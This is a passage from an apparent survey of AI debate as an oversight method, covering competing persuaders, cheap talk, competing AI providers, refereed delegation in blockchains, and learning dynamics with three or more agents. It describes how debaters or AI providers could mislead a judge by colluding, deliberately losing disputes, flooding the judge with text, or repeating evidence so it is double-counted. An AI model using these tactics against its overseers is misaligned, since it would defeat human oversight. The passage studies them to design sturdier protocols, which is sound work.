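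Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 60% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction could choose a test that flags every guilty defendant and two sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the test flags 30 guilty and 20 innocent people, so anyone it flags is 60% likely to be guilty. The judge therefore convicts 50% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

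The example can be extended with a defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal and can commission an independent test. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) note that either expert could choose a test that fully reveals the truth. Each can therefore guarantee itself the payoff it would get from a fully informed judge. These guaranteed payoffs add up to the total available, so each expert gets its guaranteed payoff in every equilibrium. The same is true for any number of experts whose payoffs add up to a fixed total.

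To see why the judge learns the truth, suppose the defence's test sometimes fails to clear an innocent defendant, leaving the judge at least 10% sure of guilt. The prosecutor can respond with a test that either clears a defendant completely or, on its own, makes the judge 86% sure of guilt. Combining 86% with 10% leaves the judge about 61% sure, so the judge convicts every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. The prosecutor then does better than it would if the judge knew the truth. That cannot happen in equilibrium, so the defence must clear every innocent defendant for certain.

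Ravindran and Cui give the exact condition for full revelation to be the only equilibrium outcome. For every pair of possible truths, at least one expert's payoff must not be a straight-line function of the judge's belief between the two. An expert with a straight-line payoff doesn't care, on average, whether the judge learns more. With only two possible truths, the condition fails only if every expert is indifferent to what the judge learns.

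If a single judge chooses from a finite list of actions, then, barring ties, the judge always learns the full truth if and only if each possible truth calls for a different action. Otherwise, the experts may hide some distinctions, but none that would change the judge's choice. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist advise a politician who would pass a strong climate law if the threat were medium or high. The lobbyists may leave the politician unsure whether the threat is medium or high, but they never hide whether it is low.

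This result also holds without opposition between every pair of experts, as long as some group of them has payoffs that add up to a constant. If the judge has just two actions, any two experts who want different ones are enough, because rescaling their payoffs makes the total constant without changing their behaviour. Once two experts are opposed in this way, adding a third neither helps nor harms. But if all the experts want the same thing, whatever a single expert would choose is still an equilibrium, however many experts there are. Ravindran and Cui therefore advise a judge who can add one expert to pick whoever disagrees most with the others.

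### When competition reduces information

When payoffs don't have a fixed total, competition can leave a judge with less evidence than collusion would. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two drug companies each decide whether to reveal how well their own drug works. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given consumer. Half of consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if they are more than 50% sure it works well. The table shows each company's share of consumers, with the first company's listed first.

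| | Second company hides | Second company reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **First company hides** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| **First company reveals** | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company does better by hiding, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would reveal. But if each company could test its rival's drug, each would want to, and full revelation would be an equilibrium. This favours debates in which each debater can investigate its rivals' answers as well as support its own.

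Gentzkow and Kamenica give a necessary and sufficient condition for competition never to be less informative than collusion, whatever the experts want. Each expert must be able to raise the evidence alone to any more informative level that the group could reach together, whatever the others provide. When this holds, collusion can't reveal more than competition, because at least one expert would prefer the more informative outcome and could bring it about alone.

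Adding a third expert can still reduce the information the judge gets. Suppose Alice and Bob each decide how many independent samples to collect. Alice's first choice is a total of zero, and Bob's is a total of one. Both have two as their second choice and like every other total less. With only these two experts, every equilibrium has more than two samples. A total of two is unstable because if Bob collected any, he would collect one fewer, and if Alice collected both, she would collect none. Now suppose Carol, who doesn't care about the total, joins them and collects two samples. Alice and Bob cannot remove these and don't want to add more, so the judge gets only two. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that extra experts cannot reduce the information in the least informative equilibria if everyone draws on the same pool of evidence, so that one expert can duplicate what another provides.

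Timing also matters for debate, because these experts choose their tests simultaneously, while debaters take turns. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when experts take turns, one may stay quiet about something it would like to reveal, because speaking would provoke others to reveal more. Ravindran and Cui find that opposed experts reveal everything under a narrower range of preferences when they take turns than when they move simultaneously.

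The other condition is that the experts have a rich enough choice of tests. Ravindran and Cui construct a zero-sum example in which two experts with only a few tests reveal less together than either would alone. Their result still largely holds, however, if each expert can repeat an imperfect test as often as it likes and can also reveal the truth outright.

### Talk that nobody can check

When experts can say anything and the judge can verify none of it, even a small bias keeps much of their information from reaching the judge. Suppose the right number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and an expert who knows it wants the judge to choose a number 0.1 higher. If the judge believed exact reports, the expert would add 0.1 to each one. The most the expert can credibly convey is whether the number is above or below 0.3. The judge then chooses 0.65 if it is above and 0.15 if it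 is below. The cutoff is 0.3 because an expert who knows that the number is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied a judge who consults two biased experts in turn. They proved that the judge never learns everything if each expert speaks only once. Adding a second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but always helps if their biases are opposed. If the experts can rebut each other, an extended debate can reveal the whole truth. This supports debate's back-and-forth format but doesn't guarantee that it will work, since these games also have equilibria in which the judge ignores everyone.

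The experts' biases don't have to be opposite if the question has several parts. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Battaglini showed in 2002 that there is then almost always an equilibrium in which two experts reveal everything they know. For example, a judge must set budgets for schools and hospitals. Alice wants to overspend on hospitals but agrees with the judge about schools, while Bob wants to overspend on schools but agrees about hospitals. The judge can ask Alice only about schools and Bob only about hospitals. Neither can affect the budget they are biased about, so neither has a reason to lie. The method fails if both want to overspend on the same thing, and adding a third expert who shares Alice's bias doesn't help.

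The experts can defeat this arrangement by coordinating. Suppose each wants to overspend by 2 on their favoured budget, and each one's loss is the sum of the squared distances between the two budgets and the levels that expert wants. If both are honest, each loses 4. If each overstates the other's favoured budget by 1, both budgets come out 1 too high, and each expert loses only 1 + 1 = 2. Alice would lose even less if she reported honestly while Bob kept lying, so they would need to deal with each other repeatedly or have some other way to enforce the agreement.

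### Competition among differently biased AI providers

The two-budget example suggests that a user might get good advice from several AI systems even if none of them fully shares the user's interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for a user who can consult systems from *k* providers. Each provider cares about what the user does, whether or not the user relied on its system.

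Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the truth is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) provider i's payoff, all between 0 and 1. The main assumption is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every truth. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' interests comes within ε of the user's. Nobody has to know the weights. But because they cannot be negative, a provider that wants the opposite of what the user wants cannot count in reverse.

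In one example, a doctor consults AI systems from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug. If every relevant company takes part, each prescription commercially benefits exactly one of them. The commercial interests then add the same amount to the companies' average utility whatever the doctor prescribes, so the average matches the doctor's interests exactly.

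In the first theorem, the providers commit in advance to how their systems will converse, and the user responds as well as possible. If any provider's system could by itself teach the user the best action, then in every Nash equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system.

- Suppose one provider switched to a perfectly helpful system. The user would learn the best action and take it, whichever provider had switched.
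- In equilibrium no provider gains by switching, so each likes the current outcome at least as much as the helpful one.
- Any weighted average of the providers' payoffs must therefore also be at least as high under the current outcome. One such average matches the user's payoff to within ε, so the user can lose at most ε on each side of the comparison.

Equivalently, if competition leaves the user more than 2ε worse off, at least one provider would gain by telling the truth. As in Milgrom and Roberts's condition, it is enough that, for each falsehood, one expert gains by exposing it. Adding a provider cannot increase ε, because its weight can be set to zero.

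A second theorem replaces the ideal user with one who reports honest estimates in each round and usually picks the option that looks best. It assumes that the user's and the providers' information overlap, so that knowing one makes the other less useful. The user's payoff then comes close to the best possible, but the guarantee improves very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two actions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula's main error term falls to 0.1 only after about 120 trillion rounds. Real conversations may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show this.

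In the third, more practical theorem, the user evaluates all the systems and then relies only on the best one. The loss is again at most 2ε, with no assumptions about who knows what, because a provider can win over the user only by offering something better than the current favourite. This is hard to apply to oversight because the user must be able to tell which system gives the best results, even on questions the user cannot check.

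These guarantees depend on the providers responding to one another. Collina and colleagues give an example in which a defendant is guilty with probability 2/3 and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's payoffs add up to the judge's, so the main assumption holds exactly. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor provides no evidence, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence designs a test that gets half of guilty defendants acquitted. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3 instead of the maximum of 2.

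### How likely the providers' biases are to cancel out

Debaters who care only about the verdict do not satisfy the main assumption. If Alice always wants "yes" and Bob always wants "no", no average of their payoffs depends on which answer is true. For a yes-or-no question where the user gets 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, the smallest possible ε is 1/2. The bound then allows the user to lose up to 1, which is already the largest possible loss. Ravindran and Cui's result covers these debaters, but it requires evidence that can settle the question.

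Collina and colleagues suggest that the assumption might hold if all developers try to match the user's interests and their errors are independent and random. Their formula for how many providers would be enough for a simple average gives 415 with ten actions, ten possible truths, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights, but there are far fewer than 415 leading AI developers, and their errors are unlikely to be independent. If training on similar data gives every system the same bias, every weighted average has that bias too.

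The experiments test whether mixtures of AI systems match a target better than any single system. In one, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 ethical scenarios under a baseline prompt representing the user and 100 rewordings representing the providers. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. A second experiment used 100 versions of a film-rating prompt to match average human ratings. The best weighted average reduced the error by 71%, or by 75% when the weights didn't have to add up to 1. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

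In simulated markets with up to five or six providers, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum. Adding a second provider usually raised the payoff significantly.

This is encouraging but limited evidence. In the first two experiments, the providers were the same model with different prompts, so they were probably less strategic than competing companies would be, and more alike in some ways. The experiments measured average error, while the theorems generally need a limit on the error for every action and every truth.

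The theorems also assume that providers act separately. A few colluding providers would have trouble misleading the user, because if they gained while the user lost more than 2ε, some provider outside the group would be worse off and would want to expose them. But if all the providers colluded and could pay one another, they would maximise their total payoff, which corresponds to a simple average. In the film experiment, the simple average matched human ratings less closely than the best single system did.

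*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different interests. Under its strong condition, each provider's interests are roughly a weighted sum of the users' interests, and every user has some weight in at least one provider's sum. A weaker condition requires that, for each user, a weighted sum of what the providers want from that user is close to the user's own interests. This condition can also cover providers who only want as many users as possible to take a particular action. The reward Bergemann, Koh and Morris designed in 2026 corrects for two agents' biases directly instead of relying on a market to cancel them out.

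### Debaters who partly care about the truth

Debaters might also have mixed motives. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, model two debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each starts with a random opinion on every proposition under debate. An argument of the form "p, therefore q" rules out every set of opinions in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose opinions no longer fit moves to the nearest set that does. Its final payoff is

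w × (number of true beliefs) − (number of changes of mind),

where w measures how much it cares about the truth. With w = 3, for example, a debater would accept up to three changes of mind to gain one true belief.

If w is low, it is an equilibrium for both debaters to refuse to argue, and on average each is right about half of the propositions. If w is high and the debate is short, both argue in the way that exposes the most errors. In longer debates, one debater argues this way while the other chooses arguments less likely to upset its own beliefs, and so benefits from the first debater's work. If debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, refusing to argue becomes more common, because a bad argument can rule out the truth.

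Caring more about the truth can make the debaters less accurate in a narrow range of cases where both choose their strategies at random. In such an equilibrium, each debater must keep the other indifferent between its options. If one starts to care more about the truth, the other has to use helpful arguments less often to keep the first indifferent.

The model has only two debaters and no judge, so it is weak evidence about oversight. But the 2018 debate game also penalises a debater for changing its answer. Adding a small reward for accuracy would give debaters a similar mixture of motives, and a slightly larger reward might not always make debates more accurate.

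### Judges who misread the evidence

The results on persuasion assume a judge who takes in all the evidence and weighs it correctly. Suppose Alice supports her answer with a study that is right 70% of the time, and Bob cites an equally reliable study that supports the opposite answer. A judge who started at 50% should stay there. If Carol then cites Alice's study again and the judge mistakes it for new evidence, the judge's belief in Alice's answer rises to 70%, even though Carol has added no information. Copies of one model could easily repeat one another in this way.

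Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that no expert can drown out the others with useless messages. AI debaters can produce far more text than a person can read, and Kenton and colleagues had to impose a word limit even with an AI judge. Adding debaters worsens this problem unless they share a fixed amount of the judge's time.

A harder problem is that the strongest of these results need at least one expert who can establish the truth alone. Milgrom and Roberts's experts can publish proof, Ravindran and Cui's experts can choose a test that settles the question, and any provider in Collina and colleagues' first theorem can teach the user the best action. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't do any of these things.

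## Checking a computation with many rival claimants

A party that has carried out a long computation can prove the correct result on its own, because fixed rules determine every step and anyone can check any single step. Suppose a referee needs the result of a computation that is too long for its own machine. Several parties with faster machines each report a result. At least one is honest, but the referee doesn't know which, and the others may coordinate.

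The referee can't safely accept the most common result, because the liars may outnumber the honest party. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) lets small computers outsource work on large public records, such as Bitcoin's list of transactions. It finds the correct result as long as at least one server is honest, even if every server gives a different answer.

### Finding the first wrong step

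*Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) explains how to check a computation when claimants disagree about its result. In a computation of 2³⁰ steps (about 1.07 billion), each step changes the machine's state, meaning everything in its memory. Suppose two parties agree on the starting state and the rules but report different results.

1. The referee asks both parties for the state after 2²⁹ steps, the halfway point.
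2. If their answers match, they first disagree somewhere in the second half. If not, they first disagree in the first half.
3. The referee asks about the midpoint of that half and continues in the same way.
4. After 30 questions, one step remains. The parties agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
5. The referee carries out that step and rejects the party whose answer is wrong.

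The honest party always wins because it reports only true states. Any state both parties agree on is therefore true, so the disputed step starts from a true state and the honest party's next state is correct.

A machine's memory may be far too large to send to the referee, so the parties send a hash, a short fingerprint of the machine's state. Finding two states with the same hash is infeasible. The hash is built from a tree of smaller hashes, which lets a party prove what one memory cell contains without revealing the rest. The referee sees only the few cells that the disputed step uses. A computation a thousand times longer requires only ten more questions.

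Canetti, Riva and Rothblum tested a prototype on Windows programs running on commercial cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of their protocols is now in commercial use, where it gives competing providers a reason to be truthful.

### From two claimants to eight

If eight parties report eight different results, the referee can eliminate the liars through repeated searches. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes a method in which the referee looks for a step before which all the remaining parties agree and after which they don't. The referee then checks that step and eliminates everyone who got it wrong. Each search removes at least one liar, so seven searches are always enough.

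The referee could also run disputes between all pairs at the same time, or pair the parties off in a knockout bracket. The table below compares the methods for a computation of 2³⁰ steps. The last column counts the questions that the referee must ask one after another.

| Method | Disputes in total | Disputes for the honest party | Successive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | Up to 7 | Up to 7 | Up to 210 |
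| All pairs at once | 28 | 7 | 30 |
| Knockout bracket | 7 | 3 | 90 |

With 1,024 parties, the honest one could face 1,023 disputes under either of the first two methods but only ten in a bracket.

If seven of eight parties lie, they gain nothing by agreeing on one false result. They would win a vote, but their version of the computation must still contain a first wrong step, and the referee can find it no matter how many parties support it. Their agreement also helps the honest party, which then has to refute one false result instead of seven.

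In the yes-or-no model, this referee is a judge with an accuracy of 1, however many debaters are on each side. Under the single-prize rule, each of n debaters can then guarantee itself at least 1/n of the prize by being honest, even if the others form a coalition. These guarantees add up to the whole prize, so each debater gets exactly 1/n in every equilibrium.

### Losing on purpose

The bracket can fail when several parties report the same result. Nehab and Teixeira explain that a saboteur can report the true result and then deliberately lose its dispute by misstating the memory's contents at some midpoint. If the referee lets the saboteur represent everyone who reported the true result, this loss also eliminates the honest party, which made no mistake. If the referee instead treats them as a team, the members can contradict one another about the intermediate states. In the worst case,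 colluding saboteurs can force the honest party to prove every step of the computation.

Nehab and Teixeira solve this by making each party commit at the start to every state of the computation, not just the last. A tree of hashes compresses this history into a short fingerprint. When the referee asks about a midpoint, the party must prove that its answer belongs to the history it committed to. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) says that such commitments "reveal lies instead of just liars". Parties with the same history form a team, and any member can safely answer for the others because each question has only one acceptable answer.

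Computing a hash after every step is slow, so Nehab and Teixeira hold the tournament in stages. The parties first commit to states at wide intervals. When a dispute narrows to one interval, they commit to more closely spaced states within it.

In one test, an honest party defeated 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over a program of about 10.2 billion steps. The tournament took 128 minutes with the parties sharing one 48-core machine. Nehab and Teixeira estimate that it would take about 72 minutes if each party had its own processor core. Running the program once took 109 seconds, or 250 seconds including computing the hashes for the first stage.

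### Floods of false claimants

Blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together, have made these disputes a practical problem. Because blockchains are slow and expensive, systems called optimistic rollups process transactions elsewhere and post the results to a blockchain such as Ethereum. If someone objects to a result, the blockchain acts as the referee. When anyone can take part, one attacker can enter under thousands of names. These false claimants can't win a properly defended dispute, but they can delay the outcome or exhaust the honest party's money.

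The attacker may also be able to keep the honest party's messages off the blockchain. Designers usually assume this could last up to a week in total. The referee can't tell a blocked party from one that refuses to answer, so it has to allow for that week before it declares a default.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a delay attack on the original dispute system of Arbitrum, a rollup. One of N conspirators backs a false result and the others back the true one. Before facing any honest party, the liar faces the other conspirators, each of whom loses as slowly as possible. The delay lasts roughly 2N challenge periods of at least a week each, so ten conspirators could hold up withdrawals for about 20 weeks. Because of this risk, Arbitrum originally let only an approved group take part.

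Making losers forfeit their deposits makes false claims expensive, but if each deposit goes to the winner of that dispute, an attacker who controls both sides pays itself. An earlier scheme that Nehab and Teixeira discuss destroys half of each loser's deposit, so the contest is no longer zero-sum. Dave, the protocol that Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira designed, can instead hold the deposits until the whole dispute ends and then give them to whoever defended the true result.

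In the original permissionless tournament, the honest party faces one opponent at a time, and doubling the number of false claimants adds only one round. But every round must allow for another week of blocked messages. Dave allows for that week only once per dispute. At the recommended settings, claims meet in groups of up to four, and each round lasts 18 hours. A claim that fails to win its group gets a mark. The referee eliminates the claim only when blocked messages could no longer explain all its marks. Claims with similar numbers of marks meet each other, so the attacker can't sacrifice half its claims to keep the other half unmarked.

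Nehab and colleagues calculate that a lone honest party facing a million false claimants would need about 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), with 3 for a deposit and about 7 for transaction fees. The attacker would forfeit 3 million ether. The dispute would last about 35 days, or 50 if the attacker also used its full week of blocking.

These times are based on the most damaging strategy that a computer search found in disputes with up to 4,096 claimants. Nehab and colleagues have not proved that it remains the worst strategy in larger disputes. The limit they proved allows about 312 rounds at these settings, or 234 days, even without blocking.

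Arbitrum chose a faster and more expensive design, BoLD, which it launched on its main network in February 2025. BoLD also uses committed histories but runs the disputes in parallel. Arbitrum states that a dispute ends within seven days if the honest side can pay its costs. A result challenged at the last moment is therefore final within 14 days. The honest side needs to send at most around 60 transactions, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025).

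The recommended deposit for posting a result is 3,600 ether, with further deposits of 555 and 79 ether for disputes at finer levels of detail. Honest parties can pool their money without trusting one another, and they recover their deposits if they win, but they still must have $1 available for every $6.46 that attackers spend. Arbitrum considered raising this ratio to 1,000, but that would have required an initial deposit of about a million ether.

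Nehab and colleagues compared the systems under an attack costing 3 million ether. The honest party eventually recovers the amounts shown.

| System | Deposit (ether) | Other spending (ether) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissionless tournament, single stage | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week |

Two of Dave's designers also created the permissionless tournament, so they have an interest in the comparison, but their estimate for BoLD is close to what Arbitrum's own ratio implies.

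*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) limits the honest party's deposit in another way. The protocol pays out the winnings from each round before the next begins, so the honest party can afford about twice as many disputes each round. Starting with one dispute, it could defeat 1,023 challengers in ten rounds.

All these systems need somebody to check the results. Checking takes effort, and a party gains little from it if the results are nearly always correct or somebody else will check them. Arbitrum cites research on this problem, which resembles the volunteer's dilemma. Without a reward for taking part, the parties randomise in the only equilibrium. A reward for checking makes a predictable equilibrium possible.

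### Provers that cooperate, compete or work for pay

In refereed delegation, the honest party only has to run the computation and answer questions about it. Complexity theorists also study parties with unlimited computing power, called provers, and ask which problems a verifier limited to polynomial time can decide with their help. With a single untrusted prover, the verifier can decide every problem in PSPACE, the same class that optimal two-player debate reaches.

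Classical systems with several provers assume that the provers cooperate to persuade the verifier but can't communicate once the questions begin. For example, Alice and Bob claim that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The verifier picks two neighbouring countries at random, asks Alice for the colour of one, and asks Bob for the colour of either the same country or the other. Their answers must match if the country is the same and differ if it isn't.

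If the map has no such colouring, any plan Alice and Bob make in advance fails for at least one pair of questions, so enough repetitions will probably expose them. If they could talk during the test, they could fit their answers to each question. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1991 that two provers who can't communicate let the verifier decide every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Adding more provers doesn't enlarge this class.

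Provers can also compete, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no". If both hear everything, the verifier can again decide any problem in PSPACE. If it can question them privately, it can decide any problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Feige and Kilian's work on this model in the 1990s was a forerunner of refereed delegation.

Turning each side into a team doesn't necessarily help. Gutoski showed in 2010 that a verifier who asks each prover one question can decide only problems in PSPACE with two teams of two, the same as with two single opponents. The result applies when teammates can correlate their answers in any way that doesn't let them exchange messages.

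In rational proofs, which Azar and Micali introduced in 2012, the verifier pays the prover and assumes that the prover wants to maximise its payment. Suppose the prover must state the fraction of inputs for which a program outputs "yes". The verifier tests one random input and pays the prover by the quadratic score used in forecasting. The prover maximises its expected payment by stating the true fraction, but an error of δ lowers that payment by only δ². With 2³⁰ inputs, miscounting by one lowers the expected payment by about a billionth of a billionth of the maximum payment. A prover that ignores such small losses might not bother to count correctly.

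*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) extended the idea to provers that maximise their combined payment. For example, two provers might answer a yes-or-no question from NEXP. If they say "no", they receive 1/2. If they say "yes", they must take a classical two-prover test, which pays 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. Suppose a false "yes" passes at most a third of the time. When the true answer is "yes", they can prove it and earn 1. When it is "no", bluffing earns at most 1/3 on average, so they earn more by saying "no", and the verifier can trust that answer without a proof.

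*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017), by the same researchers, studies provers that each maximise their own payment, given what the others do. If misleading the verifier must lower a prover's payment by a noticeable amount, the verifier can decide every problem in P^NEXP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with correct answers to NEXP questions. The provers aren't playing a zero-sum game, because their total payment can vary. They must also keep their payments separate, because sharing them would give the provers the incentives of a team.

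| Provers | Problems the verifier can decide |
|---|---|
| Several, at least one of which honestly runs the computation | Any that the honest party can feasibly compute |
| Two opponents that hear everything | PSPACE |
| Two opponents that answer privately | EXP |
| Two or more partners kept apart | NEXP |
| Several, each maximising its own payment | P^NEXP |

### Debates in ordinary language

Refereed delegation relies on a referee that never misjudges the last step, so false claimants can only waste time and money. The judge in an ordinary debate may get even a single step wrong, so each additional match is another chance for an honest debater to lose. If the judge is right about each disputed step 90% of the time, independently, an honest debater wins the three matches needed to win a bracket of eight 73% of the time. If it must instead face all seven rivals one at a time, it survives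 48% of the time. In a bracket of 1,024, it must win ten matches, which happens only 35% of the time.

Repeated checks help if the mistakes are random. A majority of three judges who err independently would be right 97.2% of the time, which would raise the honest debater's chance of winning a bracket of eight to 92%. A designer could also eliminate an answer only after several losses, as Dave does. Neither method helps if every judge misreads the same step.

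Committing to a history is also harder in ordinary language, because a true answer may have many sound arguments for it, while a computation has only one correct history. Two honest debaters could defend the same answer differently, so neither can simply take over the other's case. A saboteur could also adopt the true answer and argue for it badly, so a judge who groups debaters by answer shouldn't let one debater represent the group.

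Bisection also requires the honest party to know the correct state at every midpoint, which a debater facing an obfuscated argument does not. Doubly-efficient debate is closer to refereed delegation, but it needs complete written arguments, which many real questions don't have. *Refereed Learning* uses two competing provers to help a weak learner assess machine-learning models, and it finds that known protocols for refereed delegation don't appear to apply directly even to this more technical task.

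A developer decides how many debaters take part, so false identities are less of a problem than on a blockchain. But a debater could still raise more objections than the judge can check. Requiring a deposit for each objection would discourage this, but it would also discourage honest critics when the judge is fallible. Suppose a debater gains 1 if the judge upholds its objection and loses 3 if the judge rejects it. The debater gains on average only if the judge is more than 75% likely to uphold the objection. If the judge recognises real errors only 60% of the time, the debater would leave them unmentioned.

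Separate questioning may be easier to adapt. A judge could ask two copies of a model about overlapping parts of the same argument, without letting either see the other's answers, and look for contradictions. This wouldn't expose false answers that are consistent with each other. If the answers are in ordinary language, the judge would also have to decide whether two different answers contradict each other.

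## What learning agents do in games with three or more players

Training may never reach an equilibrium. The debaters all try out strategies and shift towards those that earn more reward, each adapting while its rivals do too. With two debaters and a zero-sum reward, the average strategies of no-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium. With three or more, the theorems guarantee much less, and most experiments have used small games rather than debates.

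### No-regret learning with many players

The average joint play of no-regret learners approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium with any number of players, but such an equilibrium can include choices that are worse than an alternative whatever the other players do. Suppose Alice and Bob each win 1 from Carol when they tell the same one of two stories, and nothing when their stories differ. A debater who tells a story carelessly also loses 0.1 to Carol, whatever anyone else does. If Alice and Bob switch between the stories together, telling each one half the time and always carelessly, each gets 0.9. A debater who instead always told one story carefully would match the other only half the time and get 0.5, so neither has any regret. Their play is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though each would have got 0.1 more in every debate by telling the same story carefully.

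Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, cite a proof that these equilibria can consist entirely of strategies that are always worse than an alternative. But learning algorithms usually abandon such strategies, according to MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. A more practical problem is that agents trained separately may do poorly against each other. MacQueen and Wright cite experiments in which agents did much worse against agents from another run of the same algorithm, even though the runs differed only in their random numbers. This doesn't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because their equilibria are interchangeable.

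Play can also keep moving even when its average settles. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied learners that choose the mix of options that would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty for relying heavily on a few of them. When such a learner adjusts continuously, its average regret after time t is at most a constant divided by t, whatever its opponents do. But in a zero-sum polymatrix game with an equilibrium in which every player uses all its options, play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. In a three-player version of Matching Pennies, the players' strategies circle a line of equilibria without getting closer to it.

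In *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, Bailey and Piliouras (2019) show that these learners follow the same kind of equations as a frictionless physical system. When two players learn Matching Pennies by gradient descent, for instance, their distance from the equilibrium stays constant, like the energy of a weight bouncing on an ideal spring.

A designer who stopped training at an arbitrary moment would get debaters from some point on this orbit. In a polymatrix game, the designer could instead save many versions of each debater and pick one at random for each debate, which reproduces the debaters' average play. The learners that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied can settle in a zero-sum polymatrix game only if it has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it. The yes-or-no model with the pairwise rule meets this condition whenever q is above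 1/2.

### Regret minimisation applied to debate

Debates also have far more strategies than the games these algorithms usually handle. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (2023), Hazan estimated that a debate has perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, since any sequence of words is allowed. The computing time of standard no-regret algorithms grows with the number of strategies.

*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an AI model can find the best response to everything its opponent has done so far. That ability alone isn't enough for an efficient algorithm, but if the model adds random noise to the value of each option before choosing the best, the average regret after T debates falls roughly in proportion to √(ln N / T), where N is the number of options. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ options, ln N is about 693, so about 69,000 debates would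 bring the average regret to 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

The paper's algorithm also limits internal regret, which is what a player could have gained by replacing one particular option with another every time they used it. Players with low internal regret approach a correlated equilibrium, which is stricter than a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hazan said the algorithm was not yet practical, but that the idea of adding noise might still improve debates.

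In a small test, copies of GPT-3.5 debated 100 reading questions before another copy that could not see the text. The judge was more likely to choose the correct answer when the experimenters both added noise to the scores the debaters saw and sampled the debaters' words more randomly. The improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Nobody trained the debaters, so the test doesn't show whether learning would converge.

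The paper covers two-sided debates, where the average strategies from any coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium. With more debaters, this still holds in zero-sum polymatrix games, such as the yes-or-no model with the pairwise rule, but it can fail under the single-prize rule. Limiting internal regret doesn't solve the problem, because players who take turns being the lone dissenter in Odd One Out are already in a correlated equilibrium.

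### Alliance dilemmas

Hughes and colleagues asked whether simple learning agents would form coalitions that benefit them. They began with the standard definition of a social dilemma, in which two players can each cooperate or defect. Let R be each player's payoff if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a social dilemma if

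- R > P and R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited, and
- T > R, which tempts players to defect out of greed, or P > S, which makes them defect out of fear.

The dilemma is strict if 2R is also greater than T + S, so that the players do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that arises between two players of a zero-sum game when the other players' strategies are fixed.

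Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random symmetric games with three players and two options each. In each game, they fixed one "stubborn" player's probability of choosing the first option at 11 levels. In 54% of the games, the other two players faced an alliance dilemma at one or more of these levels, and 12% of those games contained a strict one. Dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable.

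The researchers then studied learning in Odd One Out and in a game called Matching. In Matching, a player whose pick differs from both others' gets nothing, and the other two share the prize. If all three agree, they share it equally. The table shows Alice's and Bob's payoffs in both games when Carol always picks heads.

| Alice's and Bob's picks | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
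| Both tails | 1/2 each | 0 each |
| One heads, one tails | 1/2 for heads, 0 for tails | 0 for heads, 1 for tails |

In Matching, Alice and Bob do best if both pick tails, but a player who picks tails alone gets 0. If Bob picks tails with probability y, Alice expects y/2 from tails and y/2 + (1 − y)/3 from heads. Heads is better unless Bob is certain to pick tails, so both learn to pick heads and get 1/3 each.

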